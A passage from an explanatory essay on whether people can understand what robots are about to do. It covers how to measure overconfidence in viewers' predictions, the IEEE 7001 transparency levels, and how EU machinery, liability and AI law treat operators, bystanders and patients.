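The last step, subtracting the percentage of correct answers from confidence, does not work for Cohen and colleagues' study because its viewers rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, not as a percentage.

Suppose the hospital's supplier shows three versions of its robot approaching a junction, each to 100 visitors:

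| Version | Correct answers | Average confidence | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| With a smiling face | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| With a turn signal | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

With the face, 40 out of 100 visitors are wrong about where the robot is going, and most of them must be fairly sure of their answer for average confidence to reach 90%. These confident but mistaken visitors are the most likely to step into its path. The plain version is about as hard to predict, but its viewers know that and will probably wait. With 100 viewers, each percentage of correct answers could be off by up to about 10 points, which is too little to explain a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

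An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. If visitors are 90% confident and 60% correct, while an equal number of nurses are 50% confident and 80% correct, both averages are 70% and the excess of confidence over accuracy is zero. Designers should therefore calculate this excess separately for each group who will meet the robot. They should also include an empty explanation for comparison, as Eiband and colleagues suggest. For a robot, this could be a light that blinks at random. If the random light raises confidence as much as the real one, people are responding to the presence of a signal rather than to its meaning.

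A test of whether people understand a robot should cover more than its next movement. Everyone in the smoke-filled building could tell where the robot was pointing, and would have passed a test on that alone. The useful questions would have been whether its sensors could detect a blocked exit and what it would do if its map was wrong. For the hospital robot, viewers should be asked whether it will stop for a bare hand on the bed rail, whether it can detect a foot under the blanket, and whether anyone is watching through its camera.

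Video tests are limited because people at a screen may not act as they would in smoke or on a ward. Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave in to the robot without becoming more confident, so measuring confidence alone would not have shown how much the robot influenced them. Wagner also found that people's accounts of what they had done often conflicted with their recorded movements. Designers also need to watch people near the real robot, with the robot moving slowly and someone ready to stop it.

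The requirement must be that people understand a robot correctly, including what the robot cannot do, what it cannot detect and who may be controlling it, because a smile and a fluent sentence can be enough to make its behaviour seem understandable. Meeting this requirement will sometimes mean making a robot seem less capable. Robinette and colleagues found that people questioned the guide robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. If a guide robot has just gone to the wrong room when an emergency starts a few minutes later, it should display "Follow the exit signs" rather than light up and point with both arms.

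## What standards and law require

From 20 January 2027, European law will require the makers of some machines to ensure that the machines communicate what they are going to do and why. This idea took more than sixteen years to move from a list of principles to a binding rule, and the group of people it protects changed during that time.

### From a principle to a scale

Boden, Bryson and colleagues drafted five rules in 2010 at a meeting of two British research councils, and formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots, because the group thought only humans can be responsible for what robots do. The fourth rule is that designers should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

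The group imagined people becoming attached to a robot toy, and its manufacturer then claiming that the toy has needs that cost money. They accepted that a robot may seem intelligent, as long as anyone who owns or interacts with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. They found this rule the hardest to phrase, and wondered whether robots should carry bar codes or appear in a public register. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, later questioned whether the rule is correct about the nature of robots.

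A hospital patient could learn from a bar code that the machine by the bed is a delivery robot, but not which way it is about to turn. The fifth rule, that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, is more useful to bystanders. Boden and colleagues suggested a register like the one for cars, especially for robots that roam outdoors or work in schools and hospitals.

The British Standards Institution incorporated the EPSRC principles of robotics into BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson (2016) reports in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the guide lists deception, intended or not, and anthropomorphism as hazards. A designer who follows the guide would look for and reduce the risk from a misleading smile, much as they would for a sharp edge.

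IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering body IEEE, turned transparency into something an assessor can grade. Alan Winfield, who had also co-written the principles and the case for an ethical black box, chaired the group that drafted it. The standard distinguishes users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, so a robot can score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. For users, the levels are roughly these:

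1. A manual or similar material explains how the system behaves in typical situations.
2. Users can practise with interactive training material.
3. Users can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done.
4. Users can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs.

To reach level 3, the hospital robot could have a button marked "Why?". A nurse who sees it leave the bed presses the button, and the robot says, "Two wristband scans failed, so I cancelled the delivery." An assessor can check that the button works, that the answer comes at once and that it matches the robot's record of the scans. But level 3 only requires the robot to have this function, so a robot could reach it even if half the nurses misunderstood the answer. Level 4 would do more for safety, because a nurse could ask whether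 the arm would stop for a bare hand on the rail.

The standard is voluntary and does not set the level a particular robot must reach. A hospital can still write "level 3 for users" into its purchase contract. It should also specify a level for bystanders, because the nurse's button would otherwise not help the patient.

### A legal duty to be comprehensible

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to meet the health and safety requirements in its Annex III before they sell a machine in the EU. Section 1.1.6(g) covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures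 or facial expressions, and to communicate their plans to operators in a form they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

This clause covers two of the patient's four questions. It calls for answers that people can understand, which is more than making information available, but its qualifications weaken it considerably.

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning on the ward clearly qualifies, and one that follows fixed rules probably does not. A robot whose network was trained before delivery and has not changed since is hard to classify. The distinction makes little sense for the people nearby. A patient cannot see whether a robot's software is still learning, and Sengers's animated lamp confused viewers even though a programmer had written all its behaviours.

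The words "where relevant" leave the first judgement of relevance to the manufacturer, who carries out the risk assessment. Annex III also says that if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. The maker of a robot arm that runs on a vision-language-action model could fairly argue that nobody can yet reliably explain why the network chooses an action. Saying so would be better than inventing reasons, but the maker would still have to show what the arm will do next.

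The clause also belongs to a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. An inspector who takes this aim literally would ask whether the nurse finds the robot tiring to work with, which is different from asking whether the nurse can predict its behaviour. The clause suggests facial expressions as a way of responding to people, but these are a form of the anthropomorphism that BS 8611 lists as a hazard.

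### Who counts as an operator

The most serious limit is that the machine has to communicate its plans only to "operators". Annex III defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That includes the nurse who sends the robot to the bed and the cleaner who wipes it down afterwards, but not the patient it visits. The drafters did distinguish operators from people in general, because they required the machine to respond appropriately to "people".

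Annex III treats a patient within reach of the robot's arm as an "exposed person", meaning anyone in a zone where the machine could harm them. If an operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can start while someone is there, it must give exposed persons a warning signal before it starts and enough time to get away or stop it.

A later section, on machines that move around, requires the warning only for reversing. Under this rule, a hospital robot can pull forwards away from a bedside without a signal, although a warning would be useful there too. The Machinery Regulation instead requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, and some machines may need both. The law thus relies more on the robot detecting patients than on patients understanding what it is doing.

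Detecting people will prevent many injuries, and for a slow robot it may be enough. It was not enough in West Hollywood, where the delivery robot sensed a person nearby and stopped, but then blocked the person's way.

Some other clauses do benefit bystanders. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning sound or light that is unambiguous and easy to perceive. This addresses the problem of the pilots whose display simply lost some symbols when the radio signal failed. Manufacturers must also keep an autonomous machine within its defined task and movement space, which makes it easier to learn where the machine will and won't go.

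Section 1.3.7 may be the most important clause for patients. It requires manufacturers to prevent risky contact and the psychological stress that interaction with a machine may cause, and to adapt these measures to people who share a space with the machine without working with it. Nothing in the section limits this to operators. If a robot silently approaches a patient at night, the manufacturer could hardly assess the patient's stress without considering whether the patient can tell what the robot is doing. This is an inference, though, and a manufacturer might read the section more narrowly because it appears under the heading of risks from moving parts.

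Driverless cars fall outside these rules and have their own legislation. According to the preamble to these rules, road transport without a specific EU law should be covered, except for risks that arise from travel on public roads. If a pavement counts as part of a public road, the collisions that matter most to pedestrians would be left to national traffic law.

### Records for the authorities

The Machinery Regulation also requires recording similar to part of what an ethical black box would do. Under section 1.2.1, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. A log of safety software versions and of interventions in the machine must remain available for five years.

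The only purpose of these records is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements of Annex III. They would probably show why a robot arm did not brake before it hit a patient's wrist. They need not show why a robot cancelled a delivery, which may matter more to the patient but is not a safety decision. This section also gives the patient no right to see any of the data.

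Liability law offers the injured patient more. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence to someone with a plausible claim and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume the defect. A manufacturer might object that it keeps the safety data exclusively for the authorities, and courts would have to decide whether "exclusively" is a restriction or only describes why the data exist.

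These rules come close to what Coeckelbergh asks for, since they give the affected person something they can understand and use. But the patient has to go to court first, and the directive offers no remedy to someone who was only frightened.

### Nobody has to test whether people understand

The Machinery Regulation requires communication in "a comprehensible manner" but does not specify how to measure this. Such details usually come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. No harmonised standards on AI were available under the new law as of August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

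Certifico, which matches standards to the law's clauses, lists several for section 1.1.6, including EN ISO 12100 on risk assessment, the EN 1005 series on physical performance and the EN 614 series on ergonomic design. All of these predate the clause on communicating plans. They can help a manufacturer decide how far a nurse should have to reach, but communicating plans is a different problem.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The science now includes experiments on how people misread robots, so a company whose robot starts moving without a signal would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the confusion.

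Safety engineers already test whether people understand safety symbols. The American standard, ANSI Z535.3, sets a criterion of at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% critical confusions, in which people take a symbol to mean something dangerous, such as the opposite of its message. The limit on critical confusions matters because someone who takes "do not touch" for "touch here" is worse off than someone who doesn't understand the symbol.

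In Cohen and colleagues' study of the four-legged Spot robot, text would pass the first criterion, speech would narrowly fail, and lights would fail badly, even though participants could choose from a list of answers. A manufacturer might reasonably object that a robot's movements are harder to read than a printed symbol and that 85% is too strict. The standard could then set a lower figure for harmless mistakes and keep the strict limit on dangerous ones. A test for robots should also compare people's confidence with their accuracy.

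### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

Until July 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, were also due to apply to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products for which most of the Act does not apply directly. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

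The more detailed requirements on AI are supposed to remain. The Commission must write them into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, the clause on comprehensible communication will therefore apply without those requirements. EUROGIP thinks the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

Some of the requirements that the Commission must reflect concern understanding. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and to give deployers enough information to interpret the system's output. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This oversight requirement resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and would help a nurse who supervises a robot. It is again a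 duty towards people who work with the machine.

Article 50 of the AI Act, on transparency, is more relevant to bystanders. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines give humanoid robots and companion devices as examples, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, mentions care robots and robotic pets, and explains that interaction involves a possible two-way exchange of information or actions.

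A hospital robot that answers questions fits this description. It is less clear whether one that only drives past people does, although a robot and a pedestrian who adjust their paths to each other are in a sense exchanging actions. The duty does not apply when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, as it often will be with a wheeled machine that has no face.

Few patients wonder whether the robot uses AI, and learning from the notice that it does wouldn't help them understand what it is doing at the bed. For a remotely operated robot, the notice would address the wrong mistake, because a visitor to a home with a NEO robot needs to know that a person may be watching through its cameras.

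The third paragraph of Article 50 is better suited to shared spaces because it requires deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features to inform everyone exposed to them, whether or not those people interact with the system. If the hospital robot analysed faces for signs of distress, the hospital would also have to tell the patient in the next bed. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the information must be clear, come no later than the first interaction or exposure, and meet the applicable accessibility requirements. Accessibility matters for a blind patient, who could not read a printed notice.

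The Omnibus may have created a gap in the duty to tell people that a system is AI. It lists the only articles of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50, which contains that duty, is not among them. The delegated acts do not have to reproduce it either. If a robot has separate systems for speech and for detecting people, the speech system is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 50 would still apply to it. But if a single learned network did both jobs and counted as high-risk, the wording suggests that its provider would not have to tell people that it is AI.

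It would be odd if a robot escaped a transparency duty because it was more dangerous, and the legislators may not have intended this. The problem may not arise until August 2028, when the rule classifying such products as high-risk begins to apply. The guidelines do not settle the question, since they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Cars that have to be heard, and robots that must not fall

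Vehicle law goes further than machinery law in one respect, because it requires a signal meant to inform bystanders. Electric cars are so quiet at low speed that pedestrians may not notice them. EU rules therefore require new electric and hybrid cars to emit a sound from standstill up to about 20 kilometres per hour, and when reversing. The sound should make the vehicle's behaviour easy to recognise and should sound like a car with an engine. Pedestrians, including those who cannot see, can then hear the car speed up or slow down without learning a new code.

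Rules for automated driving are less developed. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to switch on its hazard lights, a signal drivers already know, when it begins an emergency stop on its own. The engineering association SAE International has recommended turquoise lamps to show that an automated system is driving, and in 2023 Mercedes-Benz received permission to use them in California and Nevada. The lamps don't show whether the car is about to set off or has detected a person crouching in front of it.

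Standards work on humanoids has concentrated on balance. ISO 25785-1, which experts were drafting in 2025, concerns industrial robots that must actively keep themselves upright. Balance is a sensible place to start, since a heavy robot that falls can injure someone even if it signalled clearly. In the same year, an IEEE study group said that humanoids needed standards for human-robot interaction, as well as for stability and classification. People are particularly likely to judge a humanoid's abilities by their own, so a standard that covered only balance would leave out much of what makes a humanoid hard to predict.

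### Law and ethics, audience by audience

The European rules match the ethical arguments quite well for people who work with a machine and much less well for everyone else:

| Audience | What the ethical arguments ask for | What European law asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Correct expectations of the machine's next action and its limits | Comprehensible communication of plans and reasons, where relevant |
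| Remote supervisors | Enough understanding to intervene and to answer for the result | A complete and accurate view of the machine, and alerts about danger |
| Bystanders | Movements and signals they can read in time, and someone to ask | Detection of people, fault warnings, protection from stress, and sometimes a notice about AI |
| Investigators | Records of what the machine registered and why it acted | One year of data on safety-related decisions, for national authorities |
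| People harmed | An honest explanation they can use | Disclosure of evidence through a court |

Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine that needs a remote supervisory function may not operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to safety, but only with a view of the machine and its working area. The Regulation gives bystanders no right to know that the machine has a remote supervisor.

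The law requires comprehensible behaviour for operators, the group that could best manage without it because they also have manuals, screens and colleagues to ask. Putting operators first is still defensible. They spend all day with the machine, and a manufacturer can identify and train them. Annex III also ranks information below safer design and protective devices, and removing a hazard is better than explaining it to a frightened patient.

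The argument from respect has the least support. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can demand an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, in areas such as credit, employment and welfare. This is close to Vredenburgh's right to explanation, but it does not cover a delivery robot that cancels a patient's medicine. No clause requires a robot to give way fairly in a corridor, and 1.3.7 applies only if the encounter is stressful enough to count as a risk.

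Many duties that arise from respect also fall on deployers, whereas the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers. It leaves member states free to protect people while machines are in use, so national rules could cover whether robots may enter wards at night or how closely they may pass a bed. Annex III requires the instructions for use to include the manufacturer's name and address, but the patient will probably never see those instructions and would in any case want to ask the hospital.
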